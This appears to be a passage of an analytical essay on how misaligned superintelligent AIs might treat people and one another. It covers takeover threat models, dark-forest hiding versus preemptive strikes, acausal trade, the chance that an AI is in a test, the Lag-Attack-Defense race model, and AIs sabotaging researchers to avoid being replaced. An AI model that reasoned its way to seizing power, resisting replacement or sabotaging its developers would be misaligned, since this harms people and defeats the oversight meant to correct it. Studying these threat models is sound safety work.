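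Redwood Research puts the chance of at least a small motive of this kind at about 85 per cent. One reader who shared many of its intuitions put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. A small motive might not save people if several AIs were competing in an industrial race, or if an AI was so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal. It would also do little to protect them if killing them helped the AI seize power. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and carry about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction.

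The bar for survival in these estimates is low. An AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive might destroy the natural world and keep them in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which Redwood Research counts as survival if the people scanned would agree to it. Preserving Earth itself would take more resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have.

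## Holding back for fear of stronger rivals

The AI in Redwood Research's estimates has already seized almost all power, so whatever it leaves to people is a small loss to it. An AI that had only recently become very capable would know much less about its own position. Another laboratory might secretly have a stronger system, and older AIs might exist elsewhere in the universe. Several writers argue that such doubts would make even a selfish AI hold back. Some add that it would have to fear rivals of its own making.

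### Hiding or striking first

In Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, civilisations keep silent because a more advanced one may destroy any that reveals itself. Readers call this idea the dark forest. The investor Albert Wenger applied it to artificial superintelligence in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on the blog Continuations. The argument needs four premises:

- An AI cannot tell how many other superintelligences exist.
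- The others would attack one that tried to dominate, even if they cared no more about people than it did.
- They would notice it by the resources it gathered.
- It could pursue its aims well enough with few resources.

If all four hold, the AI should stay small. Wenger admits that a world of many superintelligences could go badly in other ways, for instance if they joined forces against people.

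The last premise fails for an AI that always wants more. The third is plausible, since a large system is hard to conceal. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) points out that any computer gives off waste heat, which limits how large one can be without being noticed. But a small system may not be able to hide either, if it runs on computers that a company owns and monitors.

Wenger also compares the AIs to the nuclear powers, which have avoided war because each could destroy the other. The comparison doesn't fit hidden AIs well, because a weapon deters only an enemy who knows about it, and a hidden AI has told nobody that it exists. An attacker might still hold back if it thinks someone it has not found is watching.

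*The Silent War*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name A. Nobody, starts from the same uncertainty and concludes that an AI's safest course would be to destroy a rival before the rival could act, because it could never be sure that the rival would keep a truce. The attacker would stay hidden while it located the rival's computers, power supply and backups, and then disable everything within seconds. People would see only that an advanced system had failed for no obvious reason. The attacker would eventually attack people too, because they could build more rivals.

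A. Nobody recognises that a superintelligence might keep copies of itself in many places, and answers that the attacker would wait until it could reach all of them. This is a large concession, because an attacker that insists on certainty may wait for a very long time, and until it strikes it behaves exactly like Wenger's cautious AI.

Neither writer gives numbers, but a small model shows where they part. Suppose that life in hiding is worth 50 to an AI, and that being the only superintelligence left is worth 100. It has n rivals. While it hides, each of them has a chance q of finding and destroying it. If it attacks, it must destroy them all, because any survivor will retaliate, and each blow has a chance f of being final. The AI should strike if

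100 × fⁿ > 50 × (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance that a blow is final | Chance that each rival finds a hidden AI | Hiding is better against |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | two or more rivals |
| 70% | 10% | three or more |
| 70% | 20% | six or more |
| 90% | 2% | nine or more |
| 90% | 10% | no number of rivals |

If an attack is at least as likely to eliminate a rival as hiding is to evade one, the AI should attack no matter how many rivals there are. If an attack is less likely to work than hiding, the AI should hide once there are enough rivals, because the survivors will turn on an attacker, as in a truel (a duel among three people).

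Uncertainty about how many rivals exist is another reason to hide. Suppose an AI has found one rival, with f at 70 per cent and q at 10 per cent. If there are no others, striking is worth 70 and hiding 45. Now suppose there is an even chance that three more rivals exist that it has not found, and that they would destroy any attacker. Striking is then worth 35 and hiding about 39. An AI cannot aim at rivals it has not found, and this seems the main weakness in A. Nobody's case. In an open letter to future AI systems, Chakrabarti (2025) uses the same uncertainty to argue against harming people, since one of the hidden rivals might share human values and would then fight an AI that harmed them.

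### An agreement between strangers

An AI that wants a lot will give up much of it by hiding from stronger rivals. It might prefer to reach an agreement with them, but it cannot negotiate with rivals it has never met. Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, reposted in 2017, imagines how such an AI could reach an agreement anyway.

More than two billion years ago, a newly built AI starts running on a distant planet. The universe is already very old, so the AI is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and one even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead. The AI therefore models this older rival in its own mind and bargains with the model. It first threatens to develop weapons that would make whole regions of space useless to the winner.

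In the model, however, the older AI was once in the same position. When it first came into existence, it could not know that it was the oldest, and it too expected to meet something stronger. Every new superintelligence would therefore gain from a rule that the strong spare the weak, and each can work out that the others will see this. The stronger AI might leave the weaker one its own star system, or the two might adopt an average of their goals. The new AI accepts the rule without communicating with anyone.

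Philosophers and AI researchers call this kind of bargain acausal trade. According to the online reference page *Acausal trade*, both agents commit to cooperating, and each has reason to think the other is doing the same. Each must also infer that a suitable partner may exist. Alexander's AI is an easier case than most because it expects to meet its rival one day, so it is predicting how a future negotiation would go.

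The AI may be unable to make this prediction. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that most discussions of acausal trade assume the two parties can model each other in detail. In reality, each would know only what it could deduce from its general picture of the universe, and there are more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe.

Even an AI that predicted its rival correctly might get poor terms. One of the story's readers observed that the terms would depend on the weapons available. If the weaker AI could wreck nearly everything the stronger one owned, the two might split the universe evenly. If it could destroy only its own territory, the stronger AI would get the better deal. If it could destroy nothing quickly, it could only enjoy what it had until the stronger AI arrived.

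### What insurance is worth

The rule in the story is a form of insurance, which is worth more to some agents than to others. Suppose two AIs are equally likely to turn out to be the stronger, and the stronger one takes everything unless they have agreed to share equally. If an AI values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much to it, then a guaranteed half of the universe is worth the same as an even chance of the whole, and it gains nothing from the agreement. Another reader of the story pointed out that an AI of this kind would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of filling the universe with paperclips than be sure of filling half.

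Now suppose that value rises with the square root of resources, so that each extra galaxy matters less than the one before. Half the universe is then worth √0.5, or 0.71, while the gamble is still worth only 0.5. Economists call such an agent risk-averse. Most of the benefit doesn't require an even split:

| Share promised to the weaker AI | Value of the agreement if value is linear | Value if it follows the square root |
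|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The objection removes only the value of insurance, so a linear AI might still have other reasons to agree. Sharing would spare it the damage of a war, as in Fearon's bargaining model. If two AIs wanted different things, such as metal and sunlight, a bargain could also give each of them most of what it wanted.

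Timing also matters, because the square-root AI prefers an even split only while it thinks its chance of being stronger is below 71 per cent. Once it is sure it is stronger, it has nothing left to insure against. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the same difficulty among human powers. If they make no deal before one pulls ahead, the leader has no reason to make one afterwards.

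Alexander answers that the AI should think of itself as a procedure that many agents share. If it would break the rule once it found itself the strongest, so would the older AI, and it could not have counted on that AI's mercy. This argument works as long as the AI suspects that something stronger exists. Once it no longer suspects this, it would have to keep the rule without gaining anything from it.

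### Promises to those who do not exist

The older AI in the story also demands that every AI spare any species that might one day build another AI, because it could never have existed if an earlier superintelligence had wiped out the species that built it. It vows to destroy any AI that would not have spared its own makers. This part of the agreement protects living beings, including people, whom the rule about sparing weaker AIs does not cover.

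It is also much harder to defend. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, calls it insurance against never existing, and argues that the offer always comes too late. If you learned that there was an even chance you would have been born with quite different values, ones you find stupid, you would have no reason to serve those values now, although a version of you that could have bargained before birth might have agreed to. An AI is in the same position from its first moment, because it already exists and no promise will make its existence more secure.

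Armstrong allows that an AI might profit from joining if a large network already punished those who refused, and that it might also agree if it could not tell whether it was the real agent or a simulation taking part in the negotiation. One of the story's readers argued that without such a network, an AI would do better to make peace with any superintelligence it met and conquer every species that had not yet built one. Enforcing the rule would also be dangerous, since an AI that had been conquering for longer would probably have more resources.

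These objections seem right. An AI can reasonably insure against meeting a stronger rival, because that might still happen, but the danger of never having existed has passed.

### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) makes a broader argument that does not depend on a single older rival. The cosmic host is whatever being or group of beings has the most influence over existence as a whole. It might be alien superintelligences, a god, or the operators of a computer simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

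Members of the host might have settled on common norms, either by dealing with one another directly or by predicting what the others would do. A new superintelligence would then have a selfish reason to be modest and cooperative, because its behaviour could affect how they treated it. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to recognise such reasons more easily than people do. But he notes that some of them may depend on a particular kind of uncertainty and could disappear as an agent learned more about its situation, which is also the difficulty with insurance.

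*What can we say about the cosmic host* lists the argument's assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in something like our sense, able to coordinate, and interested in what happens far away. Their preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. Each assumption is open to doubt. Some civilisations might be indifferent to everyone else, or might be lying dormant until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient. An AI might also be unable to work out by thought alone what the host wants, or even whether there is one.

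The simulation version is the most relevant to an AI on Earth, because the AI's makers have an obvious reason to run a simulation. Chakrabarti's letter warns that an AI that sees a chance to destroy people may be in a test they designed. Suppose that a successful takeover in the real world is worth 1 to the AI, failing the test is worth 0, and restraint is worth x in either case. The AI should hold back if it thinks the chance that it is in a test is greater than 1 − x. That threshold is 10 per cent if restraint is worth nine-tenths as much as a successful takeover, and 99.9 per cent if restraint is worth only a thousandth as much.

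Bostrom makes a related distinction between goals that a modest amount of resources can largely satisfy and goals that always call for more. Most people would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, but an AI that values resources linearly would be indifferent. Bostrom suggests that it may be technically easier to give a superintelligence a goal of the first kind than to align it fully with what people want. If so, developers could give an AI a reason to be cautious even if they failed to make it care about anyone.

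### The economy of the jungle

An AI might also have to fear a rival it had built. The economist Joshua Gans developed this argument using the model in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007), which replaces trade with force. Everyone is ranked by strength, and anyone can take whatever a weaker person holds. An allocation is a jungle equilibrium if nobody wants anything they are able to take.

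Suppose there are three people and three houses. Ann is the strongest, then Ben, then Cal. Ann likes the lake house best and takes it. Ben also wants it but cannot take it from her, so he settles for his second choice, the house on the hill. Cal gets the one by the road. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that under standard assumptions such an equilibrium exists and is efficient, which to economists means that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. This outcome is efficient in that sense, even though Cal gets only what the others leave.

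Cal has a house only because Ann can use just one. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that each person can consume only a limited amount, and remark that otherwise the strongest would get everything. Richter and Rubinstein (2024) list other simplifications in *No Prices No Games!*: the ranking is fixed and known to all, the stronger side always wins and loses nothing by taking things, and the weak cannot combine against the strong. The model therefore leaves out the dangers that restrain a strong player in a truel.

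In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything. But a new AI starts with no power and must spend resources to acquire it. Gans supposes that it robs the weakest people, uses some of the proceeds to become stronger, and moves up the ranking as long as the next person's holdings are worth more than the resources needed to overpower that person.

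Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1, and the AI must spend 40y² units to reach strength y. It should go up to strength 1, where it takes all 100 units and spends 40. If it had to spend 100y² units instead, it should stop at strength 0.5, where it takes 50 units and spends 25, and leave the stronger half of the population alone.

### A helper it could not control

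Gans then assumes instead that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a helper whose goal is power. The helper would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would seek all the resources it could get, including its maker's. The paperclip AI would therefore face the same control problem that people faced when they built it. It would end up with no paperclips, so it does better not to build the helper.

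The AI would still build helpers to do research, because in Gans's model the helpers have no power and the AI can withhold resources from them. Neither the AI nor its helpers would build a power-seeking AI, because it could become a stronger rival. All the AIs would have to get what they needed by trade, and Gans concludes that people could not be worse off for having them.

One objection is that the AI could program the helper to hand over whatever it seized. Gans replies that the helper could never be fully certain it had gathered enough, so it might keep accumulating power instead of switching itself off. He takes more seriously the possibility that a single AI could grow more powerful while keeping its original goal. It would then need no helper and could take everything after all. Gans leaves open whether this is possible.

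The conclusion also assumes that the helper is certain to turn on its maker. Suppose instead that the AI can make 10 paperclips without help, 1,000 with a loyal helper and none with a disloyal one. If it values paperclips linearly, it should build the helper as soon as it thinks the chance of loyalty is above 1 per cent. If it values them by the square root of their number, the chance must be above 10 per cent. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips is therefore one of the least likely to be put off building a helper.

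### Successors with other goals

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions about specialised helpers. Salib argues that a capable AI would have the same reason to fear an improved version of itself as people have to fear advanced AI. Most accounts of AI risk instead expect such an AI to improve itself, since greater capability would help with almost any goal.

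An AI that copies its goal into a successor might still create a rival. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible itself, the successor will want to be the one making them, and the two will compete for metal. Training both on the same reward would not guarantee compatible goals either, because training can instil a different goal from the one the reward describes. An AI that bent wire into paperclips during training may come to value bending, while a successor that found it quicker to cast them from molten metal may come to value casting. The successor would then use up metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

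Salib gives the example of an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected keys it had no use for. Its reward came only from opening chests, but it had apparently learned to value the keys as well.

Whether an AI acts on such a fear depends on the order in which it learns to do three things: improve itself, see the danger, and align a successor with its own goals. If it can improve itself before it sees the danger, it will do so for a while and then stop. If it learns to align successors first, it never has to stop. Salib thinks it will most likely see the danger first and solve alignment last, because ordinary people understand the danger, only a few can improve AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. Progress would then level off at about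 human ability, if the decision were left to the AIs.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the opposite view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. An AI could run more copies of itself, or run faster on better chips, both of which carry less risk than training a successor. Salib answers that copies may compete, that people might notice an AI building a chip factory, and that even a much faster mind might develop new priorities. This is the weakest part of the case, because an AI might gain a great deal from extra computing power without any retraining, and it could rent chips rather than build a factory.

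An AI might also hope to improve in small steps and turn back if its goals began to change. On the Alignment Forum, Salib replied that a version whose goals had already changed would want to keep the new ones. The AI would have to predict the change to stop in time, and it probably could not do that unless it understood its own workings.

Salib accepts that an AI that solved the alignment problem would lose this reason for restraint. It could then improve itself as far as physics allowed, with each version keeping the goals of the one before. People would be safe only if they had solved alignment first and applied their solution to the AI. An AI with a simple goal might find alignment easier than people do, because it would have less to preserve.

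An AI that fears its successors may still act against people. Salib suggests that AIs might agree among themselves not to improve, perhaps by showing one another their code, and then stop people from building anything better. They could corrupt researchers' data, plant errors in their software or damage their machines. This might delay superintelligence, but the AIs would be rogue systems working against their makers.

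They would have a second motive for sabotage, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. If sabotage is impossible, the prospect of being replaced makes restraint less attractive. Developers already use AI systems to help build newer ones, and an AI that declined to improve itself would not stop its developers from replacing it. Suppose the AI in the last example has a 90 per cent chance of being replaced before it makes its 10 paperclips. Holding back is then worth only one paperclip, and a linear AI should build the powerful helper if there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the helper will be loyal.

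## When a balance of power is stable, and how a head start ends it

The parties to a balance of power know about one another, unlike an AI that hides from stronger rivals that may not exist. Political scientists worked out in the 1980s when such a balance can last. Their models describe states, but the reasoning applies to any parties that want resources, want to survive and have no authority above them.

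### Why the strong may leave the weak alone

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) and *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) examine when states that compete for resources would still not eliminate one another. In the simplest case, each state holds a share of a fixed total of resources, and its strength depends on that share. States that together hold more than half form a winning coalition, which can defeat all the others. A state is essential if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it.

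| Shares (%) | Essential states | Can one be eliminated? | Can the shares change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | All three | No | Yes |
| 50, 30, 20 | All three | No | No |
| 60, 25, 15 | Only the largest | Yes | Yes |

If three states hold shares of 40, 35 and 25, any two can defeat the third. If the two larger states attack the smallest, the leader needs only a little more than 10 of the victim's 25 points to pass half, and it could then destroy its ally too. The ally must turn on the leader before that happens, so the victim survives. According to Wagner, victims stay independent partly because their attackers can't stop one another from taking too much.

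The victim may still lose a lot. It could give the leader 10 points to stop it from attacking, which would change the shares to 50, 35 and 15. Wagner credits this idea to Niou and to Robert Powell, and adds that it works only if the other attacker cannot make a counter-offer.

When three states hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the resources, the distribution stays fixed. The two smaller states together hold exactly half, which is enough to block the largest but not to defeat it. They must keep the largest from gaining anything, and if one of them attacked the other, the largest could use the opening to pass half. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls such a system frozen. It has resource stability, meaning every state can keep what it holds. The 40/35/25 system has only system stability, meaning every state can be sure of surviving but not of keeping its resources.

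With shares of 60, 25 and 15, the largest state can defeat the other two even if they unite, so they survive only if it chooses to spare them.

A state with 8 percent of the total power can be essential when one with 10 percent is not, depending on how the rest is divided. If four states hold 30, 30, 30 and 10, any two of the larger ones can win without the smallest, so nobody needs its help and the others can safely divide it up. If the shares are 48, 22, 22 and 8, the two middle states hold only 44 between them, so they need the smallest to outweigh the leader. People living among several superintelligences would have this protection only if their support could tip the balance. Collective security, in which everyone defends whoever comes under attack, might protect a party too weak to do that. Niou and Ordeshook study both arrangements in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, using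 a model where nobody can enforce an agreement.

Wagner finds that systems of two to five states can be stable, that three is in one sense the most stable number, and that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal. He also finds that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable. The 40/35/25 example suggests why. If the two larger states could bind themselves to divide the smallest so that each ended up with exactly 50, they could eliminate it without having to fear each other. The ability to verify one another's promises might therefore make superintelligences more dangerous to weak third parties.

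The simplest version of the theory assumes that strengths add up, that the larger side always wins and that neither side loses anything by fighting. In reality, a party with 52 per cent of the total strength might lose so much by attacking the rest that it would rather not. Half is better understood as the point at which the others can no longer guarantee their own survival, even by uniting.

### When one party grows faster

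A 1989 book by Ordeshook, Niou and Rose extends the theory to include growth, the costs of war and geography. They define a system as having resource stability if shares of resources can change only because some economies grow faster than others. The exception for growth matters a great deal for AI, because a system could be stable in this sense until one party held more resources than all the rest combined.

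Suppose one party holds 30 per cent of all strength and doubles its strength every 6 months, while the others double theirs every 12 months.

| Months | Fast grower's share | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 6 | 38% | 62% |
| 12 | 46% | 54% |
| 18 | 55% | 45% |
| 24 | 63% | 37% |

It passes half after about 15 months. In general, a party with a starting share s that doubles every a months, while the rest double every b months, reaches half after

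log₂((1 − s)/s) ÷ (1/a − 1/b) months.

A party that started with only 10 per cent would need 38 months at the same growth rates. If the others doubled every 8 months instead of every 12, the party with 30 per cent would need 29 months, so a modest improvement in the others' growth would delay that party by more than a year.

The others start with an advantage of more than two to one, but after a year they are barely ahead. If they intend to stop the fast grower by force, they do best to act early, even if it has threatened no one. A declining state may start a preventive war for the same reason. The fast grower could try to reassure the others by giving away some of its gains. To get back to half of the total, it would have to give up about 9 per cent of what it held after 18 months, or 35 per cent after three years.

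A head start alone may also produce the difference in growth rates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies in which AI does the work, so that more output pays for more AI labour, which produces more output. Such an economy grows faster as it gets larger. Suppose two of them start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, follow the same law of growth, and do not trade or copy each other's technology. When the larger has doubled, the smaller has grown by only half, and the larger has 67 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown tenfold, it has 86 per cent.

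Trade increases the share of world output that a country needs to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if it tried to outgrow the other countries, they could trade among themselves and grow faster than it did. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half. Forethought thinks that AI could raise the United States above that level, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change would give the United States about 70 per cent.

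The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy what a leader has to invent. To prevent this, the leader would need a large, well-coordinated effort against the wishes of its own companies, which would want to sell their products abroad. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader replies that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That seems right about leaks, but followers could still copy products such as robots by buying them and taking them apart.

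Forethought also describes a reason for restraint that resembles Wagner's. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Anyone who might end up among those 25 has a reason not to join the first bloc. A shared ideology or a government strong enough to keep its country together might remove this fear. A single AI system would face even less risk from a split, provided its copies kept the same goals.

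### Decisive advantage and the singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology or anything else, that would let its holder dominate the world completely. Holding 51 per cent of all resources might not be enough, but a party with far less might have such an advantage if it had a weapon nobody could resist.

An actor that used its advantage could create what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton could leave its inhabitants free to pursue very different aims.

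A singleton would end arms races, which Bostrom counts among its main attractions. But nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. When a single state adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave and its neighbours can overtake it, but a singleton has no neighbours. With good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last for ever.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, think people would probably be safer with several superintelligences (a multipolar world) than with only one (a unipolar world). Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. A single victor would have only that chance of sharing them, while about ten out of a hundred surviving AIs would. They concede that long wars among the AIs could reverse this judgement, since people might die in the crossfire. The example assumes that the chances are independent. If developers all trained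 their systems in much the same way, all hundred might have the same fault.

### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then ask how likely each outcome is. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model begins with two AI systems that seek power and can improve themselves. The first would like to disable the second before it becomes a threat, and the second would like to protect itself in time. The model measures everything in units of time:

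- *Takeoff time* runs from an AI's creation until it is acting freely and can begin to plan an attack or a defence.
- *Lag* is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- *Attack time* is how long the first AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* is how long the second AI needs to protect itself.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, the earliest attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The earliest defence comes after lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. The first AI wins if

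takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it drops out, leaving

attack time < lag + defence time.

If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10 days, then the first AI wins with 40 days to spare. If the lag is only 15 days, the defence is ready after 25 days and the attack comes too late. Whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade makes no difference, because a longer takeoff delays both sides equally.

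Bostrom had concluded instead that a moderate lead in time can turn into an enormous lead in ability if the last stage of development is fast enough. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it can drive its own improvement, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would therefore finish three months before its rival's AI could drive its own improvement.

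The two conclusions differ because, in the basic model, an attack's success depends only on whether the defence is ready, and a completed defence stops every later attack. An AI far more capable than its rival would presumably break through some completed defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if the chance of success depended on relative capability, the shape of takeoff would matter. Takeoff time also no longer cancels out if it differs between the two systems. If making a system safe added 20 days to its takeoff, a safe second AI would in effect be 20 days further behind.

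### Putting numbers on the race

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about them into probabilities. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, the first AI wins because the second has not finished takeoff. It also wins, even with no lag, if the defence time is longer than the attack time. The table gives Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's probabilities for someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defence time about half as long as the attack time.

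| Order, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | First AI wins |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | First AI wins |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | First AI wins |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | First AI wins |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Either |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Either |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the first AI may also win when attack time is the longest of the three. For example, a 10-day attack succeeds against a 6-day lag plus a 5-day defence.

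Their other method treats each time as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the guess is. Taking the unit to be a day, their two examples are:

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

Both results depend heavily on the small standard deviations. In the second example, the defence will be ready 12 days before the attack on average. But nobody could estimate to within a few days how long it would take a superintelligence to disable another one. If the attack took 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 15 days, the chance that the first AI wins would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 22 per cent. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting the outcome.

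### An attacker that weighs its chances

So far, the first AI attacks automatically, but in later versions of the model each AI compares the expected value of its options. Suppose the first AI values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It should attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If a failed attack were worth −100, because the rival would retaliate or refuse to trade, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent. If a failed attack were worth 60, the same as leaving the rival alone, any chance of success would be enough.

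Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first AI to attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty, partly because a rival left alone might later overtake it and attack. They expect the second AI to defend itself even when its defence will probably come too late, because a defenceless system loses everything if attacked.

Letting either AI choose to attack or defend changes little. For the second AI's attack to succeed, its lag plus its attack time must be shorter than the first AI's defence time, and it also risks defeat while it is still preparing. But if neither AI knows whether it is first, both must consider these risks. In the example with a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 10, an AI that thinks it equally likely to be first or second has at most a 50 per cent chance of a successful attack. Its attack will succeed if it is first, but if it is second, it would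 need 90 days to attack a rival that can protect itself in 10. Attacking would also leave it undefended.

Ignorance therefore helps keep the peace in this model, whereas in Fearon's account of war it can prevent rivals from agreeing on terms. The accounts differ because Fearon's rivals can bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume these AIs cannot, because the leader could take whatever the laggard offered and attack anyway. They allow that gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep a deal, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

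Having more rivals also favours defence, much as it favours hiding, with the added factor that an attacker has to divide its resources among its targets. An attacker with a 92 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals would have only a 43 per cent chance of beating them all, if those chances were independent. They would not be independent if the rivals all ran on similar software, because one flaw could then bring down many of them at once.

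Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest raising the penalty for a failed attack, keeping AI systems unsure of their position, and giving defenders a head start by using AI to find and repair software weaknesses. They are less sure about encouraging more developers, which would probably shorten the lag but would also make dangerous systems harder to find and shut down.

### How large is the lead?

Public comparisons of AI models give some idea of the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best models that companies offer only as a service. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

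Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar result from the length of tasks that models can complete. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months, and reports an estimate of four months from the research group Epoch AI. The gap is wider in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on Epoch AI's index of security skills, matches the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier.

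These figures do not measure the gap between the leading companies, which all keep their best models closed and could be less than three months apart. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a score privately well before they release a model, so the true ranking may differ from the public one. If the developers cannot be sure who is ahead, their AI systems may not be either. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, such uncertainty makes an attack less attractive.

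If the second superintelligence came 93 days after the first and needed 3 days to protect itself, the first would have 96 days to attack. If it came 177 days later, the first would have 180 days. A balance of power could survive gaps like these only if permanently disabling a rival superintelligence took months.

The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in ability that a given lag represents. Mozilla calculates that with task length doubling every 5.5 months, its 4.4-month lag means the leading models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the models behind them can. If task length doubled every month instead, the leader's tasks would be 21 times as long. This supports Bostrom's side of the disagreement about takeoff, because a lag that matters little today could matter a great deal during very rapid progress.

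### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Attack and defence times are harder to estimate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on computer security research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker finds one at random and the defender fixes one at random, the defender has only a 1 per cent chance of being safe. If the defender fixes 95 and the attacker finds 10, that chance rises to 58 per cent, and if the defender fixes all 100, it is safe however hard the attacker looks.

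AI makes it easier for both sides to look for flaws, so the theory does not predict which side will benefit more. Much may depend on how quickly the defender can fix the flaws it finds, because attackers can still exploit a known flaw on any computer running the old software.

The gap that Barry reports could help defenders for now, because the companies with the leading models have about half a year to use them to repair important software before anyone can download a model with the same skills. But the advantage belongs to whoever controls the leading model, so if that model were itself the attacker, its victims would be about half a year behind.

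In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that the balance between attack and defence with AI is not yet known. They also point out that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars between states that are good at them. An attack in the Lag-Attack-Defense model has to disable a rival permanently, including any backups, which could take far longer than finding a security flaw.

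### A lead in capability and a lead in power

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements by people who think a short lead could be decisive. Aschenbrenner, for example, argues that during very rapid progress, a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from substantially superhuman ones. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. However, the conquistadors had many thousands of local allies and could not have won on their technology alone.

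These claims don't distinguish a lead in capability from the size of the advantage it gives the winner. Roussel and colleagues treat the two as separate variables in their model of an AI race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why the first may not bring the second. If progress is gradual, no single step may be decisive. A system at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. In earlier technological revolutions, new inventions seldom brought quick military dominance.

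Rivals can also shorten the lead by training their own models on the leading model's answers, or by stealing that model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A thief would still need the computers and skill to run and improve the stolen model. States might also sabotage a project that was about to leave them behind.

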